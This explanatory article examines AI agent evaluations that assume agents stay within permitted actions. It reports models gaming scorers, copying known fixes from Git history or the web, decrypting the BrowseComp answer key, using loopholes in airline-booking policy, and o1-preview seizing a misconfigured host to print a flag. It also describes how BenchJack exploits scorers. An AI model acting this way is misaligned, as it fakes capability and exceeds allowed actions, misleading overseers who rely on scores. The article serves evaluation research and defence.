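# AI evaluations that assume the system stays within the permitted actions

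## What an agent evaluation allows, forbids and scores

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. In an agent evaluation, a designer sets a task, the agent works on it, and a scoring method turns the run into a result. Companies weigh these results when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The results also matter to regulators. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as indicators for classifying models by risk.

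The actions that the designer of an evaluation intends the agent to use make up the sanctioned action space. An agent that can run code can also do many things the designer never anticipated. An out-of-frame action is one that the agent can take but that lies outside the sanctioned space, whether or not a stated rule forbids it. Many scoring methods can't detect such actions, so when an agent takes one, its score may mean something quite different from what people think.

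### The working parts

Terms vary between laboratories, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a fairly standard list. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a success criterion, and each attempt at it is a trial, or run. The agent gets written instructions and tools, and works in an environment of files, programs and perhaps a network. It usually does so inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain the agent's actions. A program, another AI model or a person can act as the scorer (Anthropic's word is "grader"), which turns the run into a result. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, instructions and limits, so a score describes the model and harness together.

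A run leaves two records, the transcript and the outcome. The transcript contains the agent's actions, the tools' outputs and, where available, the agent's written reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a booking agent, which may say at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A scorer can use either record or both, and the choice can change the score.

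### One small task from prompt to score

Suppose an evaluation asks an agent to fix a bug in a small program that a town library uses to charge for overdue books. This example is invented, but real coding benchmarks have much the same form. The instructions explain that the program credits money to the accounts of readers who return a book early, when it should charge them nothing, and give one case, a book due on 10 March and returned on 3 March. The agent must not edit the test files. It has a command line and a file editor, and the sandbox holds the program, a few existing tests and a copy of the library's loan records.

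The designer scores the agent's work with two hidden tests. One calls a function named `days_late` with the March dates and checks that the answer is 0. The other calls it for a book five days overdue and checks that the answer is still 5. The score is 1 if both pass and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports, has the same two kinds of test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some fail until the bug is fixed, and others check that what already worked still works.

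In the run the designer has in mind, the agent lists the files, opens the right one and finds that `days_late` subtracts one date from the other, which gives −7 for the early book. It changes the function so it never returns a negative number, runs the existing tests and stops. The harness saves the transcript. The scorer restores the original test files, runs the two hidden tests and returns 1. This is the intended route, the way of solving the task that the evaluation is designed to measure.

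### Four sets of actions, and three errors

Four separate things have to agree, which is easy to overlook in that run because they all do. The agent can technically edit any file, delete the loan records and, if the network is open, download a later version of the program with the bug already repaired. The rules permit nearly everything it can do, because the only stated rule protects the test files. The designer intended the agent only to read the code, find the fault, repair it and check the repair.

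The fourth set, what the scorer can tell apart, is a way of sorting runs. If *r* is a run, *o*(*r*) is the part of it that reaches the scorer, which here is the two answers from `days_late`. The score depends only on *o*(*r*), so two runs with the same answers get the same score, however else they differ.

| What the agent does | Stated rule against it? | Intended? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops `days_late` at zero | No | Yes | 1 |
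| Makes `days_late` return 0 for the March example only | No | No | 1 |
| Leaves `days_late` alone and stops the fee at zero | No | Unforeseen, but a sound repair | 0 |
| Stops `days_late` at zero, and wipes the loan records on the way | No | No | 1 |
| Edits the visible tests and repairs nothing | Yes | No | 0 |

The special case for the March dates earns credit for an unintended solution. Every other early return still produces a payment, but the scorer never tries another date. Something similar happened in tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a program in which an assertion, a line that halts the program when some condition fails, was being triggered wrongly. The model passed by disabling the assertion without fixing the cause. CAISI notes that the evaluator wants the issue fixed, while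 the scorer checks only that the tests pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and beat an agent that ran on GPT-4o. Some requests in those tasks are deliberately impossible, and the scorer could not distinguish a reasoned refusal from an empty response.

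The third row of the table shows the opposite error, where a legitimate solution that nobody foresaw fails. An agent might leave `days_late` negative, perhaps because another part of the program uses the number to show how many days a reader has left, and put the limit in the function that works out the fee. Readers would get the right bill, but the hidden test would still fail, for a reason that appears nowhere in the instructions. OpenAI reports a real instance in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had already screened for such faults. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so many valid repairs fail. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, that rate does not apply to the rest, but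 these flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, roughly 30% of the successor's tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and some because they are too lax.

A task's instructions can also contradict its scorer. Anthropic recounts that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that some of its own tasks told agents to reach a stated threshold, while the scorer required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the stated goal.

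An agent can also do harm that doesn't affect its score. In the fourth row, the agent repairs the bug properly but also deletes the loan records to get a clean start. In the sandbox, this destroys only a copy, and the scorer returns 1, as it does for the careful run. How common this is depends heavily on what one counts. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). The procedures include steps such as asking for confirmation and checking a result afterwards, so most of these runs may have been harmless. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a narrower count, which includes only the calls that changed data in the same benchmark's airline tasks. Of those calls, 8 to 17% broke policy although the final database was correct.

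Which runs pass depends on the scorer. Im scored 2,160 τ²-bench runs by several methods, including the benchmark's comparison of databases and an AI judge that read the conversation. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2% of runs. In one run, the agent cancelled a reservation in violation of the policy. The benchmark failed the run because the database was wrong, but the judge passed it because the conversation was smooth and polite. Two human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes, and the judge passed 10 or all 11 of them. A stronger judge that was given the policy document caught all 11, but it also failed most of the correct runs.

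This trade-off has no general solution. Anthropic advises designers to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. Grading the result is a sensible way to avoid failing the library's unforeseen repair, but it also leaves the deleted loan records undetected.

People can disagree about which unforeseen moves are violations. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4-mini had to cancel two airline reservations. It upgraded one to business class, which made the booking eligible for cancellation, then cancelled both and got full credit. *Soteria* classes the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit. However, the scorer compares the resulting database with a reference, so the match may mean that the benchmark's reference answer also includes the upgrade. In that case, the disagreement is over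 how to read the policy. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy on another flight task from the same benchmark. The run was scored as a failure, but Anthropic considers it the better result for the customer.

### Two definitions of cheating

Evaluators say an agent cheats when it reaches a result by an out-of-frame action, whether or not it intends to deceive. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task "is intended to measure" and how the task is built, solving it in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* adds that the evaluator's intent determines what counts as cheating. A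 model can therefore cheat without breaking any explicit rule, and CAISI's definition does not depend on whether the model understood, or should have understood, that the solution was unwelcome.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, treats a model as cheating if it reaches the goal by a shortcut that the task "was not meant to, or should not, permit". The shortcut must also involve an action that is either "explicitly disallowed" or outside the task's scope. Each of AISI's hacking tasks therefore has a defined scope and a set of rules. In their own records, CAISI found cheating in a small share of runs, and AISI found it in every model it tested.

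Reward hacking is the older and broader term for earning a high score or training reward without doing the task as intended. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results and the model learns to do whatever earns the reward. An evaluation only records the March special case, whereas training that rewarded it would make the model more likely to repeat it. CAISI raises the possibility that models have already learned such habits before they are evaluated.

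The two definitions seem to differ most when nobody stated a rule, as in CAISI's runs of Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles from past competitions. The agent must retrieve a flag, a secret string that proves it broke into the target. Competitors have published solutions to many of the puzzles, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 found some of these on the web and submitted the flags from them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its prompts had never told models not to do this. By CAISI's definition it is still cheating, because the puzzles exist to measure hacking skill and a web search bypasses it. By AISI's definition it is certainly not "explicitly disallowed", so the verdict depends on whether it was out of scope. If a document confines the agent to the target machine, the search is out of scope. If no such document exists, the verdict depends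 on what the task was "meant to" permit, which is again a matter of the evaluator's intent. The two definitions will usually give the same verdict, but AISI's wording requires an evaluator to point to a boundary that existed before the run, which seems fairer to the model and harder to do in hindsight.

A second case, from CVE-Bench, is less clear-cut. The agent must attack a server through one particular known vulnerability, and some tasks are scored as solved if the server stops responding. GPT-4o flooded the server with data until it went down. CAISI admits that its prompt had not said the agent must use the named vulnerability, so a person with the same instructions might reasonably argue that taking the server down completed the task. CAISI still counts the run as cheating. This makes sense if the label means that the run failed to measure the intended skill, but much less if it means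 that the model misbehaved. CAISI has since added a rule that such an attempt will count as a failure.

Rules can also be too strict. The old CVE-Bench prompt restricted agents to the files and information they had received, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download the target's source code, as human researchers do. The download would break the rule read literally, but it isn't cheating under CAISI's definition. Cheating is also a narrower category than out-of-frame action. The deletion of the library's records falls outside CAISI's definition because the agent did repair the bug and the score is accurate. AISI's definition could cover the deletion only if it was a shortcut to the goal.

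### What a score is evidence for

In measurement theory, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score. It is a property of the claim someone draws from the score, as Salaudeen and colleagues stress, so the same score can support one claim but not another. A score of 1 on the library task is good evidence that `days_late` gives two correct answers. It is weaker evidence that the agent can repair bugs in unfamiliar software, an ability that is a construct, meaning that nobody can observe it directly. It is weaker still as evidence that the library should let the agent work freely on its computers.

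Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity in agent evaluations. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability in question. Outcome validity holds when the scorer reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. The March special case violates outcome validity because the scorer reports success while the bug is still there. The unforeseen repair also violates it, because the scorer reports failure although the agent has succeeded. An agent that downloads the corrected program violates task validity, because it removes the bug without showing that it can find one. Stricter tests would catch the special case but not the download. The deleted records violate neither condition, but the claim that the agent is fit for use in the library is still false, and the score was never evidence for it.

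*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automating scoring favours what a machine can easily score over what the evaluator wants to know. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

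### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do, while a propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". *PropensityBench* is about propensity, specifically what a model would do with a dangerous capability if it had one.

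Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. In a standard model of test results, the probability of success is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the system's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the probability of success. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when θ, now the strength of the propensity, lies between a lower and an upper limit. One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless system chooses the $500 option and an over-cautious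 one chooses the $10, though both may be able to calculate the averages. Across six families of models, measuring both capability and propensity predicted behaviour better than measuring either alone. None of the four propensities they studied, which included risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, was a tendency to leave the intended route, so whether that tendency fits the same curve is unknown.

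In a capability evaluation, a success achieved outside the permitted actions gives almost no evidence of whether the agent could have succeeded within them. The agent that wrote the March special case did not try to repair `days_late`, so we can't tell from the run whether it could have. Counting the run as a pass would overstate what the agent demonstrated, but the run doesn't prove the agent incapable either. The natural remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

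A propensity evaluation measures whether a model takes such actions, so closing the loophole removes what the evaluation is meant to observe. Failed attempts also count as evidence. In CAISI's SWE-bench runs, models edited test files that the scorer later restored, so the edits changed no score, and CAISI found such failed attempts much more common than successful ones. What an attempt shows depends on what the agent had been told. Looking up a Cybench answer when no rule forbids it shows a willingness to take shortcuts, but doing so despite a clear prohibition is more worrying. Models that AISI questioned afterwards often described their out-of-scope actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Vague rules also distort capability scores. CAISI observes that if some models exploit an ambiguity and others hold back, the benchmark measures that difference as well as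 skill.

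## Coding and computer-use benchmarks that check only the end state

Many of the coding and computer-use benchmarks that AI companies quote score an agent only on the end state. A program tests the finished code, or inspects the final state of a website or desktop, and returns pass or fail. It doesn't check the transcript, so the agent gets the same score however it reached that state.

### How four benchmarks decide success

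According to OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from bugs that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have already fixed. The agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. As in the library example, the tests are hidden and all of them must pass. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), the harness turns the agent's changes into a patch (a list of edits) and applies it in a separate container (an isolated copy of the software environment), where the tests run.

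Terminal-Bench sets tasks at the command line and runs its tests in the same environment the agent worked in, so the agent's installations, changes and deletions are still in effect when scoring starts.

WebArena gives the agent working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop and a discussion forum, while OSWorld gives it a desktop computer. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists how each benchmark decides whether the agent has passed. WebArena checks page content and uses a language model to judge some answers, while OSWorld uses a set of scripts. For the WebArena results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the original judge, GPT-4, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rewrote the judge's instructions, so scores from different companies may not be comparable.

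Some of the tests check too little. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, for 9.4% of the tasks the problem human reviewers cited most often was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. An audit by AI agents reached that verdict for only 4.1%.

Code can also pass the tests without being good enough for a project to accept. METR had project maintainers review patches from five models that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, along with the original human fixes. It first removed stray debugging files so that reviewers wouldn't penalise the models for clutter they hadn't been told to clear up. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) reports that maintainers would not have merged many of the models' pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes.

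### Fixes left in the repository's history

Software developers usually store the past versions of a project in a system called Git. To turn an old bug into a task, a benchmark designer rewinds the project to the version just before the fix. If the later versions stay in the container where the agent works, the agent can look up the fix. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered agents searching the Git history for information about later versions of the code, as NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, noted that November. Members of the SWE-bench team said they had believed their code already removed those versions. They thought that only recent models had found them, and only in a small fraction of runs, though they seem to have based this on a quick preliminary search.

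Researchers found the same gap in related benchmarks and measured its effect. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the code preparing SWE-bench-Multilingual, a version with several programming languages, removed later history from the Python projects but not from the others. On its 300 tasks, none of eight models scored higher after the history was removed. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. In the public containers of SWE-Bench Pro, Gupta and colleagues found that the leaked history inflated the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. Wang and colleagues cite a more extreme case, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the history.

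*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such run, on a fault in a program that filters dangerous content out of web pages. The bug report suggested that the fault had appeared before. Before editing anything, the agent looked for the original fix by searching the history once for the issue's number, and read the change it found. Programmers routinely search old versions this way, but the history they search doesn't contain changes that nobody has made yet.

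A more detailed count comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 runs of SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without telling the auditor which runs had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Across all runs, the agent found the fix online in 57% and searched the bundled history for it in 9%.

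Cursor then removed the later history, blocked internet access except for software package downloads, and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Not all newer models fell as far. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost at most 3.4 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Opus 4.8 lost up to 9.1. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the result more believable. Attempts to find the fix also became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

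Opus 4.8 could apparently repair most of the bugs whose fixes it had copied. It had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes, and its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't look them up. If it had been unable to solve any of those tasks itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%.

The 14 points aren't a clean measure of missing skill either. Closing the web also removes legitimate help, such as documentation. Some hidden tests also demand details that appear only in the original fix, so a copied or remembered fix passes while a sound independent one fails. OpenAI noticed this with GPT-5.2, which solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the bug report did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later releases.

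Removing the history is easy, but *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* warns that web search leads to the same fix, so blocking only one of these routes is not enough. Blocking both still does not stop a model from recalling what it saw in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or exact task details this way.

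*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) adds a check on how the agent reaches the end state. Its rules forbid fetching web pages and using two commands that display the version history, even though some bug reports link to pages that an agent might reasonably need. If an agent's settings can't block the commands, the evaluators search the transcript afterwards and fail any otherwise successful run that used them. This search catches violations that the tests cannot, but it is crude, because it would also fail an agent that looked through old versions for context and found nothing useful.

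### The BrowseComp answer key

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. The answers to its 1,266 questions are online, encrypted so that a search won't turn them up by accident. Checking only the final answer doesn't show whether the agent researched it or took it from the answer key.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, Claude Opus 4.6 began with a legitimate search, came to suspect that the question belonged to a benchmark, and worked through the known ones. It ruled out GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, after checking 122 of its questions. Once it had identified BrowseComp, it found the decryption method and the password in public code and wrote a program to use them. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, so it found another copy and decrypted all 1,266 answers. It did all of this with web search, page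 fetching and code execution, the kinds of tools that Anthropic had supplied for the test.

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card after an improved detector flagged more runs, but the published scores barely changed. For multiple agents working together, the detector flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions. The agents answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, the detector flagged three more cases. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

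Each correction lowered the score by three questions, but only because Anthropic treated the two sets of runs differently. If it had marked all 11 multi-agent cases as wrong, that score would have dropped by almost 0.9 points instead of 0.24. The 11 flags cover every kind of unintended solution, so they don't measure how often the model decrypted the key. They may also be an undercount, since the original detector had missed cases and Anthropic rechecked only its best-scoring single-agent configuration.

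### An airline policy with two loopholes

Such benchmarks can also fail a legitimate solution, as happened in the airline part of τ²-bench. The policy there forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and an agent had to refuse such requests to pass. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the model had found two ways around the ban. It could cancel the booking and make a new one, reasoning that neither step was a "modification". It could also upgrade the passenger to a higher cabin and then change the flights, both of which the policy allowed. In its reasoning, the model used the word "heartbreaking" about one simulated customer, who needed to travel at a different time after a death in the family.

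Anthropic's launch announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, said that the benchmark "technically scored this as a failure" because nobody had anticipated this way of helping. The system card is more guarded, describing a policy-compliant path to an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent, and a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. On that reading, the failing score was reasonable, because an airline that sells cheap tickets that can't be changed probably doesn't want its staff to find ways to change them. But the model wasn't defying the airline, since it stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic added wording to say that the policy aimed to prevent any route to a change.

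Anthropic also produced a corrected version of the airline tasks, which changed how its models compared.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 score equally well on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones. The corrections also fixed several other faults, so the loopholes account for only part of the change. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

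Princeton HAL keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, according to its *Benchmark* page. Some of the rejected tasks had reference answers that broke the airline's policy, for example by cancelling ineligible flights. Such an answer may be why GPT-5.4-mini got full credit for its upgrade, while Opus 4.5 failed for a very similar manoeuvre.

### Audits that attack the scorer

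People found all these faults by closely examining real runs. A benchmark's designers can also look for weaknesses before testing any model, by attacking the scorer themselves. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published such an audit of eight agent benchmarks, using an "exploit agent" that tried to score points without doing the work. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks.

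Wang and colleagues, also at Berkeley, automated this kind of audit with a system called BenchJack. They reviewed past cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. In some, the agent and the scorer share an environment, or the scorer runs code or relies on reports that the agent could have written. In others, the agent can reach the reference answers or has more permissions than it needs. In the rest, an AI judge follows instructions planted in the work, text matching is too loose, or the scoring logic checks for something easier than the task.

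BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the scorer handles material from the agent under test. It then searches the code for the eight classes of flaw. Finally, it builds and runs a working exploit, which confirms that the flaw is real and shows how many tasks it affects. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. Without this restriction, the audit would show only that someone with full control of the computer can change a score, which is true of any benchmark.

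Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks and found 219 distinct flaws. The exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary so much that one exploit could not cover them all. The main flaws in the four benchmarks described above were as follows.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What decides a pass | Main flaw found |
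|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Test suite | Scorer trusts results that the agent's patch can influence |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | Tests run in the agent's environment | Agent and scorer are not separated |
| WebArena | 812 | Page content and an AI judge | Answers within reach, and loose text matching |
| OSWorld | 369 | Scripts | Scorer trusts output that the agent can influence |

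SWE-bench Verified's separate container doesn't protect it, because the agent's patch goes into that container too. The total of 219 flaws is less informative than it looks, because most of them affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task does more damage than dozens that affect one task each.

An audit like this proves that a flaw exists and that an agent could use it, but not that any model has. A legitimate score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified remains legitimate even though an exploit could have produced 100%. Finding out whether a model used an exploit requires examining its runs, as Cursor did. The history leak also differs in kind from the BenchJack exploits, because an agent looking for help with a bug may come across the fix almost by accident, whereas interfering with the scorer's reports takes a deliberate effort to do something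 other than the task.

### What patching fixes

Wang and colleagues then tested whether benchmarks can be repaired. They gave each exploit to a second coding agent, which patched the benchmark, and then ran BenchJack on the patched version. The first round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack looked for new ones, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to basic design choices that a patch to the code can't undo, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

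Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro, which they chose because these benchmarks had already responded well to patching. Within three rounds and with little human effort, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% (somewhat less for AgentBench) to under 10%, and it reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Because of how the four were chosen, the result is limited evidence of how well the cycle would work on benchmarks with weaker foundations.

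A result of zero also means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The April audit reached 73% on OSWorld, and BenchJack soon exceeded 90%. The most likely explanation is that the second search was better, though the set-ups may also have differed. A third search might be better still. BenchJack looks for flaws using a list drawn from past incidents, and both the attacker and the defender in these experiments ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They could miss a weakness in every round if it is not on the list or if the underlying model tends to overlook it.

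Patching known flaws is still worthwhile because it removes the easiest shortcuts and makes an undeserved pass harder to get. But it does not stop an agent from using an exploit that neither the designer nor the auditor considered. BrowseComp's encryption was a precaution against leaked answers, and it failed against a model that recognised the test and wrote its own decryption program. Anthropic has updated its blocklist to cover the sources it knows about, but anyone can post another copy.

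BenchJack also looks only for ways to get a high score without doing the work, so it isn't designed to report a test that rejects a sound repair or a policy whose scorer uses the wrong expected answer. Tightening a scorer can make such errors more common, because a narrower check leaves less room for solutions that nobody foresaw. A benchmark in which BenchJack finds no exploitable tasks could therefore still fail an agent for a legitimate solution.

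## Hacking tests and cyber ranges: checking the route as well as the result

Hacking tests also checked only the end state at first. An agent attacks a program or a network and passes if it submits the flag hidden inside. In 2026, several tests stopped accepting a correct flag alone and began to check how the agent had obtained it.

### Why a flag looked like proof

The method comes from capture-the-flag competitions, where people attack deliberately vulnerable programs. The organisers put a secret string, the flag, where only someone who has broken in should be able to read it. If the flag has 128 random bits, a guess has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right, so nobody gets it by luck. Checking a submitted string against the flag takes no judgement and works for any technique, including one the organisers never thought of.

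A correct flag proves only that the agent got the secret. The evaluator has to assume that breaking in was the only way to get it, and that assumption failed in Cybench, where agents found published flags on the web. ExploitGym and CyberBinGym, two benchmarks from 2026, create a new flag for each target, so old flags don't work. The agent may still get the new flag through a weakness the designer didn't know about, a feature of the target that runs commands for any user, or a fault in the computers that host the test. Tests that check for damage instead of a flag have the same problem. In CVE-Bench, an agent took the server down without using the named vulnerability.

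Deciding which of these routes should count is harder than for a coding benchmark, where the designer can say that the agent should repair the program and leave the tests alone, and hardly anyone will object. A hacking test measures skill at finding ways in that nobody intended. If the evaluator rejects every route that the designer didn't foresee, the test measures how well an agent follows a known path, but accepting every route lets an agent pass by attacking the test equipment.

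### A broken target and a misconfigured host

The best-known early case appeared in OpenAI's system card for its o1 models, published in September 2024. An agent running on o1-preview had to exploit a vulnerability in a program on the test network, but the container that held the program had failed to start. While scanning the network for the target, the agent found that a misconfiguration had exposed a control interface for the host machine that ran the containers. The agent used the interface to find the broken container and briefly tried to work out what was wrong. When it couldn't repair the container, it had the host start a new copy that printed the flag, and it read the flag from the logs.

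The flag was genuine, so a scorer that compared strings would have passed the run. OpenAI described the behaviour as benign and within the range of system administration it expects of such models. It also saw elements of power-seeking, because when its goal proved impossible, the model acquired more access and used it in an unexpected way.

The run gives no evidence of whether o1-preview could have exploited the program, because the program never ran. It does show that the model could investigate a fault and take advantage of an exposed interface, as real intruders do. If the designers had left that interface open on purpose, the same run would have been a valid solution. The misconfiguration was in the test equipment, not the simulated target, but an agent that sees only machines on a network may find it hard to tell the two apart.

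### ExploitGym's two checks

Checking the route would have caught this. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a second AI agent to do that check. Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed: 520 in ordinary programs and software libraries, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

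The agent starts with the program's source code, a description of one vulnerability and an input that triggers it. The input may only crash the program, and the agent has to develop it into an exploit that runs code with privileges an outsider should not have. The agent can attack a separate copy of the target as often as it likes and reset the copy when something breaks. The flag is a string stored on that copy where no legitimate command can reach it, and a program checks whether the agent has submitted the correct string.

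If the flag is correct, the run goes to the judge, which is also an AI agent. The judge receives the full transcript, the task materials and every file the agent produced, and decides whether the exploit used the supplied vulnerability. A run fails if it relied on a different, easier vulnerability or reproduced a known public exploit. The designers also removed some shortcuts in advance. They left out programs that already let a user run commands, disabled V8's convenience functions for reading files, and blocked most internet access while allowing software package downloads.

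In one successful run, GPT-5.4 needed several steps to get from the supplied input to the flag. The five-line input set off an internal check in a debug build of V8, but it caused only a harmless error in the release build, which the agent had to attack. The agent found a variant that read memory it shouldn't have been able to read, extended this to reading memory anywhere in the process, and finally took control of the program. Along the way, it tried and failed to read the flag directly. The judge confirmed that the final exploit used the supplied vulnerability, so the run counted as a success.

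Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave each agent two hours per task. They switched off the models' cyber safeguards and the targets' standard defences. The number of correct flags often differed greatly from the number of successes.

| Model | Correct flags | Successes | Share of flags that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
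| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Together the seven models submitted 575 correct flags, and the second check rejected 206 of them, or 36%. It also changed how the models compare. Mythos Preview captured only 8% more flags than GPT-5.5 but had 31% more successes. Opus 4.6 captured twice as many flags as Gemini 3.1 Pro but had just three more successes. Mythos Preview received some additional instructions, so the comparison between the top two isn't perfectly even.

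### What the rejected flags show

Rejected flags in ExploitGym usually have a different explanation from the o1-preview case. Wang, Schiller and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found two recurring patterns. More often, while studying the supplied vulnerability, the agent noticed a more useful one nearby, such as a similar piece of code with weaker checks, and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the supplied vulnerability could not be exploited and looked for another by reading the source code or, in a few runs, by feeding the program large numbers of generated inputs. Some of the supplied vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit, since the benchmark doesn't have a known working exploit for every task.

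Wang, Schiller and colleagues regard the gap between flags and successes as "an important capability signal in its own right". They still use successes as the main score, partly because old software often contains several flaws, some easier to exploit than the intended one. Requiring every agent to exploit the same vulnerability makes the results comparable and helps defenders who want to know how dangerous that flaw is.

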